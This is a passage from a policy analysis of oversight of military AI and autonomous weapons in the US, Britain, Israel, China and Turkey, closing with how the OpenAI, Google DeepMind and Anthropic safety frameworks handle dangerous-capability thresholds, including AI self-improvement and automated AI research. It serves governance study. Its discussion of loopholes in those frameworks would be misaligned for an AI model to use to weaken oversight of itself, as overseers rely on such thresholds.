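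One analyst with experience in defence acquisition did all the ratings, so nobody knows whether another reader would have agreed. Lugo and Davis examined only guidance, and a good programme office may do much more than it requires. Their list of documents omits Directive 3000.09, so the study leaves open whether the directive makes up for the weak guidance on oversight, at least for the weapons it covers.

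Budgets are even weaker evidence of compliance. Lugo and Davis report that the Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025, and that its 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI. The second figure covers more kinds of systems than the first, and neither shows how much goes to weapons that choose their own targets.

### Replicator and its successors

Replicator was the Pentagon's most prominent attempt to buy autonomous systems quickly. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched it in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable systems within 18 to 24 months. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the Pentagon found products through an open call to industry and used a form of agreement that avoids the usual federal purchasing rules.

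The Pentagon emphasised that Replicator would stay within Directive 3000.09 and the department's AI principles. But three months after the launch, a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). More than two years later, Goussac and Boulanin found the tension between speed and thorough review still "unresolved in public documentation". The fast purchasing route did not remove the duty to hold a review, but outsiders cannot tell whether any Replicator weapon needed a review or went through one.

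The Pentagon reorganised its drone programmes twice in 2026. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the top of the department. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters by October 2027. Vincent reports that the project's leaders intended to discuss acquisition and "service-like" authorities for the command with Congress by the end of December. According to their memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

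Vincent's article does not mention senior review, but a one-page memo about deadlines would have little reason to discuss it. The proposed authorities matter more, because a command with the powers of a service, though still bound by the directive, might decide for itself whether its weapons need senior review. The services do this now, but this command's mission would be to build unmanned systems quickly.

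Some drone contracts are not evidence about autonomous weapons. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the first phase of Drone Dominance, a Pentagon competition for over $1 billion in contracts. The winning drone, from a Ukrainian company and its British partner, scored 99.3 out of 100 on tasks that included ease of use and speed of production. A pilot controls it through a fibre-optic cable. If it has no other mode, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it, because the directive excludes munitions that an operator steers by wire.

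### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

Suppliers can also try to limit how the military uses their products. Steckler reports that the military has used Anthropic's AI model Claude within the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set minimum rules for human involvement in lethal decisions, presents the refusal as part of a push under two administrations to treat AI adoption as a race.

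The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

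Officials may have refused because they objected to giving a supplier any say over military operations, so the refusal does not prove that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon. The limit Anthropic wanted would have been stricter than Directive 3000.09, which does not ban any weapon. It would also have been harder to change, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but would need Anthropic's consent to change a contract. But the limit would have been difficult to enforce, because Anthropic might never have learned of a breach in a classified operation.

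### Testing with a much smaller test office

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic operational testing, in which ordinary troops try the weapon in combat-like conditions. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests independently of the military services. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests.

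In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), using staffing data, documents and interviews with officials. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the programmes on its oversight list from 265 to 173, so the load rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. This measure is crude because programmes vary greatly in size, but staff told the auditors much the same. Some had taken on programmes in fields they did not know, and GAO concluded that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, quotes many of the audit's figures (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

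Hegseth's order also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff told auditors they had no access to the data for about two months.

Oversight is thinnest on the middle tier of acquisition, a route that skips some traditional purchasing steps to field weapons faster. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, and that in February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. According to the letter, GAO was concerned that the services may be using this route to avoid operational testing. If so, the choice of purchasing route would be creating a gap in coverage. The route also does not always save time. A separate GAO report found that nine programmes had entered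 it since 2018 with several immature technologies and had made limited progress in maturing them.

Every autonomous weapon may still have been tested. The services run their own tests, and it is unclear how many of the programmes outside the office's oversight are autonomous weapons. GAO warned of a higher risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The Pentagon says the cuts save money, and Hegseth's order put the saving at more than $300 million a year. The two legislators complain that the Pentagon has produced no analysis to support the cuts.

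The testing rules already had problems before the cuts. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's testing policies, including a call for testers to help plan purchases from the start. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter, the department had not addressed any of the recommendations by August 2026.

In *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, Terrill (2026) says that the test office had also removed all its annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. These reports were the best public source on whether major weapons worked. The law quoted in the letter requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress also meant the public to see this version, but the quoted passage does not mention publication.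 The Pentagon may therefore be able to comply with the passage without releasing the unclassified version to the public.

Even a fully staffed office would find autonomous weapons difficult to test. A conventional missile behaves in much the same way each time under the same conditions, so testers can use measurements from some tests to predict how it will behave in others. Goussac and Boulanin explain that machine-learning software is too opaque for this, and that tests reveal only some of the ways it might fail. Laboratory results can also overstate a weapon's performance. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models small enough to run on a drone perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Enemies will also try to deceive the software. In one trial, American marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

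Testers may not know that a weapon contains AI. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns of "hidden AI" and recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use it. The study advises the Pentagon to identify AI systems by the features that make them hard to test, rather than by broad definitions or self-reporting from suppliers and programme offices. Directive 3000.09, however, relies on its own broad definitions and on the services' classifications. CNAS also wants the Pentagon to turn principles such as "equitability" into measurements that testers can take.

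Public records of failed tests are reassuring in that they show somebody ran the tests and wrote down the results. For example, the Pentagon awarded the contract for THAAD, a missile defence system, in 1992 and testing began in 1995, but years of failures followed, and the army did not receive its first system until 2008. Steckler writes that in its report to Congress, Lockheed, the manufacturer, blamed rushed development and poor quality control. With fewer testers and no public reports, outsiders will find it harder to tell a weapon that passed from one that nobody tested properly.

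### Two drones from contract to combat

Outsiders can trace at least part of the history of two small attack drones from public sources, and Steckler's paper covers much of that material. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, built LUCAS by reverse-engineering the Iranian Shahed drone. Switchblade is a loitering munition that the Pentagon bought through Replicator, among other routes. In the table below, "contradicted" means that reported facts conflict with the policy or with one another. Contract databases or Pentagon files may resolve some of the unknowns.

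| Link | LUCAS | Switchblade |
|---|---|---|
| Call for offers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Contract | Documented: $30 million, summer 2025 | Documented in outline, as part of Replicator |
| Classification under the directive | Unknown | Unknown |
| Senior review, exemption or waiver | Unknown | Unknown |
| Realistic testing | Unknown | Contradicted: early tests did not prepare it for jamming in Ukraine |
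| Guidance for units | Unknown | Unknown for this weapon, but Replicator brought no new doctrine |
| Delivery to troops | Documented by its use in combat | Documented |
| Use | Documented: the war with Iran, less than a year after the contract | Contradicted: its use in Ukraine began before Replicator |

Steckler says that Replicator fielded the Switchblade drone quickly, and that it then underperformed in Ukraine because of limits in its initial testing. But the United States was already sending Switchblades to Ukraine in 2022, more than a year before Replicator began, so Replicator's haste cannot explain the early results. Those results are still evidence that testing was not realistic enough for that war.

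Both drones may well have been exempt from senior review. A Shahed typically flies to coordinates that its crew sets before launch, and a Switchblade operator normally picks the target on a video screen. If American units use both weapons in these ways, and neither has a mode for choosing its own targets, both are semi-autonomous and don't need that review. In that case the blanks in the table are consistent with full compliance, but the table would look the same if a service had wrongly classified an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous.

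Steckler reports that Replicator left units without guidance on how to employ their new systems. This is another clue to whether the systems went through senior review, because senior officials must check training and doctrine before they approve fielding. The most likely explanation is that the systems were semi-autonomous and did not go through that review. Alternatively, officials may have approved a weapon without the required evidence, or accepted a manual for it as enough.

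Outsiders also can't conclude much from the speed of LUCAS's deployment without knowing how the weapon is classified. Less than a year would be very short for two senior reviews and realistic tests of an autonomous weapon. A simple drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs only the tests, which could be quick. Outsiders would need a test report to judge whether the tests were realistic.

### Faster targeting

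So far, AI has probably affected American operations more through targeting software than through autonomous drones. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, as saying that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day.

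These figures are weak evidence of how much human judgment each target received. A single team checking 5,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 17 seconds for each, while fifty teams sharing the work would have more than 14 minutes. The number of people who check targets therefore matters as much as the speed of the software, but the Pentagon has not made that number public.

ARI argues that people under time pressure tend to approve whatever the machine recommends. It proposes a law that would give a human at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Investigators could check compliance in a system's logs more easily than they could check for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a person could still wait five seconds and then approve the target without thinking.

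As long as a person approves each target, the Pentagon can treat software such as Maven as outside senior review. If that approval is only a formality, there is a procedure gap, but most of the records that could show it are secret. Official inquiries sometimes disclose such records. The military is investigating an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 175 children and teachers. Steckler does not blame AI for the strike, but the investigation could establish who selected the target and what they checked.

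### The case for speed

The Pentagon argues that slow approval is dangerous. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and adoption at "wartime speed". In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered faster adoption of military AI and a new version of Directive 3000.09.

There is good evidence for part of this argument. Goussac and Boulanin note that an enemy can counter new AI within months, while the F-35 took from the mid-1990s until 2011 to go from concept to first delivery. Drones that can finish an attack without a radio link are also much harder to jam. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although their strikes are still imprecise. If a review delays such a weapon by a year, soldiers may die because they don't have it.

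The Fire Scout, an uncrewed navy helicopter for surveillance and targeting support, shows how long approval can take. The military declared an urgent need for it in 2011, the navy awarded a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew in 2013. The navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after six more years of testing and development and eight years after the urgent need was declared. Accidents still grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the navy decided to retire it.

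THAAD, however, was late partly because its development was rushed. Steckler thinks testing should depend on the weapon. An advanced fighter should get years of evaluation, while troops can test a cheap drone in the field and discard it if it fails. This is sensible when the main risk is wasting money or losing a mission, but less convincing for a drone that selects its own targets, because a cheap one can kill the wrong people as easily as an expensive one.

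The argument for speed also applies more to purchasing and testing than to senior review. The Pentagon has said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review by 2019, so the reviews cannot have delayed any weapon before then. The services may have avoided proposing weapons that would need a review, but that kind of delay leaves no public record.

Some of the caution comes from the troops. A defence official told Steckler that in 2024, while the navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. More testing and training beforehand might have got the software into use sooner.

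## Other countries' principles and the weapons they have used

Few governments have as extensive a public record on autonomous weapons as the United States, with its directive, audits and budget lines. The records for Britain, Israel, China and Turkey each have different gaps. Britain has published detailed rules but very little about the weapons they govern. Israel has published few rules, but its intelligence officers have told reporters how they chose targets. China defines the weapons it would ban so narrowly that hardly any weapon fits. United Nations investigators linked a Turkish drone to a battle in Libya without establishing what the drone did there.

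### Britain: detailed rules and unnamed weapons

In June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence published five principles for military AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Staff must consider a system's effects on people, make clear who is responsible for it, understand it well enough for their role, reduce bias and harm, and show that it is reliable. Weapons that identify, select and attack targets must also have "context-appropriate human involvement". According to an annex, Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them".

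The annex's promise is hard for an outsider to check, because it rules out only weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement, and the ministry decides how much involvement is appropriate. Under the policy, that involvement can consist of setting a weapon's operating limits in advance. The policy's example is a ship's defences that open fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. The Royal Navy has long carried the Phalanx gun, which the Pentagon counts as autonomous, yet Britain can truthfully deny having fully autonomous weapons. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

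The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive issued in November 2024, turns the principles into duties. It distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, which makes breaches easier to identify. At the start of a project, the team must assess and rate its ethical risks. Projects with a critical rating go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a very senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers, while an individual service can approve those with a minor rating. If a system presents an unacceptable risk, staff must halt its development or use until they can manage the risk.

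The rating covers only residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. A team that is too confident in its safeguards could therefore give a dangerous system a low rating and keep it from reaching senior officials. Teams may also tailor requirements they cannot meet, as long as they assess and manage the added risk. The cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells staff who fall short to plan how to comply. This fairly reflects how new the field is, but it makes it hard to tell whether a team has broken the rules or is still working towards meeting them.

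The directive does not list compliant systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. That is reasonable, since an army can use the same drone carefully or recklessly, but it gives outsiders no worked example. They also cannot redo a rating, because the published directive leaves the method to separate guidance and replaces references to other internal rules with a placeholder.

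Asgard is a British Army network that uses AI to help find targets and match them with weapons. The army tried it out in Estonia in May 2025. The directive covers decision-support tools as well as weapons, so it applies to Asgard. Asgard's team should therefore have a risk rating, an approval and a written account of where humans are involved and who is responsible. None of these seems to be public, so an outsider can't tell whether the team followed the directive.

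In the UK, each of 17 defence organisations, from the army to the nuclear weapons establishment, has a senior officer for responsible AI who must submit a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements. It describes implementation as "at a formative stage" and identifies a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem, which is more candid than most official self-assessments. It also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but readers cannot check this because it names no weapon and reports no refusals. The summary refers to "the report's recommendations", but the published version does not list any.

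The UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel includes academics and a campaigner against harmful weapons. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022) record members asking how the principles would be put into practice, but as of June 2022 the panel had played no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive provides for a review at least every two years, so the first was due by November 2026. Outsiders could use a new edition to look for a revision gap, for instance by checking whether any "must" had become a "should".

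### Israel: a rule known mainly from a denial

Israel appears to have published no equivalent of the American or British directive. Its clearest statement of its rules on AI and targeting came in April 2024, when the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded to accusations in the press. The IDF told *The Guardian* that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own additional restrictions.

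The accusations came from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets, which had interviewed six intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. The officers described a system called Lavender that rated how likely a person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. After checking a sample and finding the system about 90 per cent accurate, the army allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

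The IDF replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people the army could attack.

The officers and the IDF agree that the database exists and that a person checked its output before any attack, but they disagree about what that output was and how careful the check was. If the officers are right, the army's independent examination took place in name only, which would be a procedure gap that does not exist on the IDF's account. Six people described the same practice, which is substantial evidence, but they spoke anonymously and may have seen only part of the army's work. The IDF's denial is weak evidence because the IDF provided no records to support it.

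The army's logs could largely settle whether analysts checked each name or approved names automatically. If about a tenth of the names were wrong, analysts who properly examined each one should have rejected roughly a tenth. A rejection rate near zero would suggest automatic approval. The time spent on each name would also help. Reviewing all 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The army does not appear to have released such logs.

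Suppliers may hold some of the evidence. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off certain cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after finding that its own business records supported parts of *The Guardian*'s reporting on the mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. The case concerned surveillance rather than Lavender, but it showed that a supplier could confirm part of a story that the army would not discuss.

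Even if the officers are right, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because a person approved each target, as with the Pentagon's Maven software. A country that relied only on rules for autonomous weapons would therefore have a coverage gap. The British directive covers decision support, so it would apply to an equivalent system.

### China: a ban on weapons nobody wants

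China's main commitment dates from April 2018, when it told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper gave such weapons five characteristics:

- they are lethal;
- they operate without human intervention or control throughout the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets;
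- they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

China requires all five characteristics together, so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition. The Israeli Harpy drone would fall outside it because it attacks only enemy radars and does not learn. Almost any other weapon would be exempt if it had an off switch. China repeated the five characteristics in a 2022 working paper, which called weapons that have them "unacceptable" and proposed that states regulate, rather than ban, autonomous weapons that remain under human control.

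No sensible commander would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that attacked at random, and international law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore keep its promise without giving up any weapon it might want. This very large coverage gap is in the text itself, so an outsider can find it without knowing anything about the Chinese arsenal.

Evidence about China's arsenal comes mostly from purchases and displays. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles were the largest category. The notices show what the military wanted to buy, but "intelligent" may describe either a vehicle that steers itself around a ditch or one that selects its own targets.

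The Blowfish A3 is an armed helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the American defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes, and press reports linked his remark to the Blowfish. The evidence that the drone can select its own targets is therefore a sales claim repeated by a rival government, and both the company and Esper had reasons to exaggerate. It is unknown whether the Chinese military uses the drone that way.

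In September 2025 China showed uncrewed aircraft and armed ground robots at a military parade in Beijing. A parade is good evidence that a country has built a system, but spectators cannot tell whether a person or the system itself would choose the targets.

China's own account has remained general. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, President Xi Jinping said in November that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but the report does not connect this to weapons. No breach of China's commitment has come to light, but because the commitment is so narrow and there is so little evidence, this is almost no guide to how China uses autonomy.

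### Turkey: the Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The Turkish company STM makes it, and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) describes STM as state-owned. The drone became famous because of two sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (March 2021), which monitors an arms embargo.

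The panel was describing an offensive by the UN-recognised government in Tripoli against General Khalifa Haftar's forces. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

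Many news outlets reported this as possibly the first time a machine had hunted people by itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* went further and treated the use of autonomous weapons there as established. But the campaign's quotation from the report leaves out the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", so the sentence seems to name one possible attacker instead of two.

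Those two sentences do not establish that a Kargu-2, rather than an ordinary drone with a remote pilot, carried out any particular attack. They also do not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target by itself, because its operators may have kept the data link open even if it was programmed to work without one. They do not identify who launched or programmed the drones. As KPBS (2021) pointed out, the report also does not explicitly say that the autonomous weapons killed anyone.

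Some readers thought it did, because the next paragraph mentions "significant casualties". *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints an article from *The Verge* that described the casualties as Haftar's troops. In the panel's text, however, the phrase refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, vehicles that carry missiles and guns.

Experts quoted in the same article disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no proof that it had. McDonald added that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute any loss to one weapon. Kallenborn conceded that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly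 like a Kargu-2 used manually". Wreckage and video can therefore show that the drone was there, but establishing its mode would require its software logs or a credible account from its operators.

The drone's manufacturer, STM, advertised onboard machine learning that could respond to moving targets, including people. After the UN report attracted attention, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Either the marketing or the denial may be misleading, or STM may mean that the drone can track a target by itself but needs a person to order the strike.

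Turkey does not seem to have had a published policy on autonomous weapons in 2020 that it could have broken. Its clearest commitment came in October 2021, when NATO, of which it is a member, adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Even if a Kargu-2 did select and attack soldiers in 2020, the attack did not breach these principles, because Turkey only accepted them the following year.

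The panel's clearest finding against Turkey was that it had violated an older and much more precise rule, a 2011 Security Council resolution that prohibited supplying weapons to Libya. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among the violations. The Turkish government has defended its help as support for Libya's legitimate government. The panel could reach a finding because the embargo concerns where a weapon came from and where it went, which investigators can often establish without knowing how its software works.

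The same list of transfers includes an Israeli-made Harpy, with no state named as responsible. The Harpy is less disputed than the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous weapon, yet it received far less attention, perhaps because it targets radars instead of people.

STM has since sold the Kargu to other countries. NATO's principles cover the AI that its members develop and use, so they do not bind a buyer outside the alliance. Turkey could follow all six principles and still have no control over how a foreign army uses the drone.

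### Why "human control" is hard to measure

All four countries can say that they favour human control and be right by their own definition. Suppose an army sends out a loitering munition to look for enemy vehicles. "Human control" could mean any of the following:

- a commander approved the operation;
- an operator set the area, the time limit and the type of target;
- an operator could call off the attack;
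- an operator approved the particular vehicle;
- an operator approved it after examining the evidence independently.

Under British policy, setting limits in advance can be sufficient control. The IDF says its analysts examine the evidence independently. Under China's 2018 definition, the ban does not cover a weapon that somebody can switch off. A Kargu-2 that attacked without a data link would fail the stricter tests, but it would pass if setting the area and type of target counted as operator control.

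To check a promise of human control, an outsider needs to know which decision a human must make, what that person must know, how much time they have and what record they leave. The British directive comes closest to requiring these details because it makes teams document where humans are involved in each agreed use of a system. An inspector with that document and the system's logs could compare the plan with what happened.

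The multilateral declarations contain much less detail. NATO's principle of "governability" includes, among other things, a call for "appropriate human-machine interaction". Under the American-led Political Declaration of 2023, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of AI "effectively and appropriately". Each government decides what is appropriate, and neither text creates an inspector or requires a public report. Goussac and Boulanin note that such initiatives may also have no institutional link to the officials who buy weapons.

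Diplomats have good reasons to accept vague wording. States with different weapons and different legal views can sign the same text, and they may agree on more exact wording later. A precise declaration might attract only countries with nothing to give up. But vague wording does not guarantee support. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

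Whether a country signs a declaration is a poor guide to what it will accept. In September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries at the previous summit, in Seoul, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that China did not sign. But two months later, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to something else in the blueprint, or preferred to make the promise directly to the United States.

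### An agreement without a text

The White House at least published a sentence stating what Biden and Xi had agreed, and an official Chinese summary included the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Outsiders could not verify compliance, but they knew what the two leaders had promised.

President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes a general remark by Xi about human control of AI but doesn't mention military decisions.

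AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent making three different promises about AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or "SI". He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

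If a general ordered an offensive and a drone in it selected and destroyed a lorry without human approval, this would break a rule about "any military decisions". It would probably satisfy the rule about launching major operations, because a human launched this one. Under the rule about "major military actions", the answer would depend on whether destroying one lorry is major. Bessent was speaking in an interview, so the differences may be accidental, but no official text shows which version the leaders accepted, if any.

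The five kinds of gap are of little use here. Nobody can tell which activities the promise covers, what triggers it or what procedure it requires, so no conduct could clearly contradict it. Either government could also change its interpretation without anyone being able to tell, because there is no earlier wording to compare. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

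The agreement may still matter, because the leaders may have given private instructions to their armed forces, and an understanding between them could make it easier to negotiate details later. For now, a more modest promise from September is easier to check. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and officials can at least confirm whether the channel exists and whether anyone answers.

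### The four countries side by side

| | Britain | Israel | China | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No fully autonomous weapons; context-appropriate human involvement (June 2022); duties for staff (November 2024) | Analysts examine each target independently (army statement, April 2024) | Support for a ban on using weapons with five characteristics (April 2018) | NATO's six principles (October 2021) |
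| Named system | Asgard | Lavender | Blowfish A3 | Kargu-2 |
| Stage reached | Field trial in 2025 | Use in war | On sale; Chinese military use unknown | Exported; reported in combat in 2020, mode unknown |
| Kind of source | Official policies and self-assessment | Anonymous officers and an official denial | Position papers, sales claims and a rival government | UN investigation, marketing and press |
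| State's own account | Governance matches the level of AI activity | Lavender is a database, and people check targets | AI should stay under human control | Help for Libya's legitimate government; STM denies autonomous strikes |
| Gap | None shown; records not public | Procedure gap if the officers are right | Coverage gap in the definition; no breach shown | None shown on autonomy; the UN panel found an embargo violation |

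The last row partly reflects how much is public about each country, so it should not be read as a ranking. Israel faces the most serious allegation about how its forces use AI, partly because it has used such systems heavily in a long war and partly because its officers talked to reporters and its press published what they said. A Chinese officer with a similar story would have far fewer ways to tell it. Britain has invited criticism by publishing its rules and admitting that it is still at an early stage of applying them.

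This bias can be large. Suppose two countries each break 20 promises. Journalists, courts and auditors uncover 12 of the breaches in the first country, while outsiders learn of only one in the second. A simple count would make the first country look twelve times worse. If it then broke only ten promises, and outsiders still found 60 per cent of them, it would look six times worse than the second country, which was breaking twice as many.

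Counting breaches only among the promises that outsiders can check would reduce the bias but not remove it, because journalists and investigators tend to look where they already suspect trouble. A country can also publish a lot and still be hard to check. Britain has released many pages about its procedures but almost nothing about how they applied to any one weapon. A fair comparison therefore has to report how many promises outsiders could not check, and must not count them as kept.

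## What AI safety frameworks promise and how their text changes

AI companies publish their safety frameworks in full, and outsiders can often compare several versions, while few armies disclose as much. Readers can tell from a framework's text how firm a promise was and whether the company still makes it, but not what the company did.

### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company was rewriting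 the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, meaning that it poses a new kind of danger, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this lets OpenAI resume development once it has described the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. Another passage probably closes this loophole by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but the framework gives no figure for "sufficiently". A critic's forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

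OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert threshold that a model reaches as it comes close to a dangerous level. The company must then assess the model and draw up a response plan. The plan will usually consist of safeguards, but the company may move the alert threshold instead if it judges that the danger is still distant.

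Before releasing a model that has reached a dangerous level for misuse, Google DeepMind must judge that safeguards have brought the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". This requirement does not apply to internal use or further development. In making this judgment, the company may consider whether rivals have released similar models with few safeguards. The framework also recommends a level of security against theft for each threshold, but the company may proceed with less if it considers its security adequate, for example because it matches that of rivals. The decisions the text does assign, such as approving a small release to trusted testers, go to "the appropriate governance function". An earlier version named three councils, according to Zhu.

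Anthropic used to make the simplest promise. It described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 (2026) lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and commits Anthropic only to the first. At the threshold for automated AI research, for example, the industry column requires a strong argument that even a company's own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. In its own column, Anthropic promises security research, logs of all critical development work and published risk reports, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

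Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that rivals' models already pose, the decision also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

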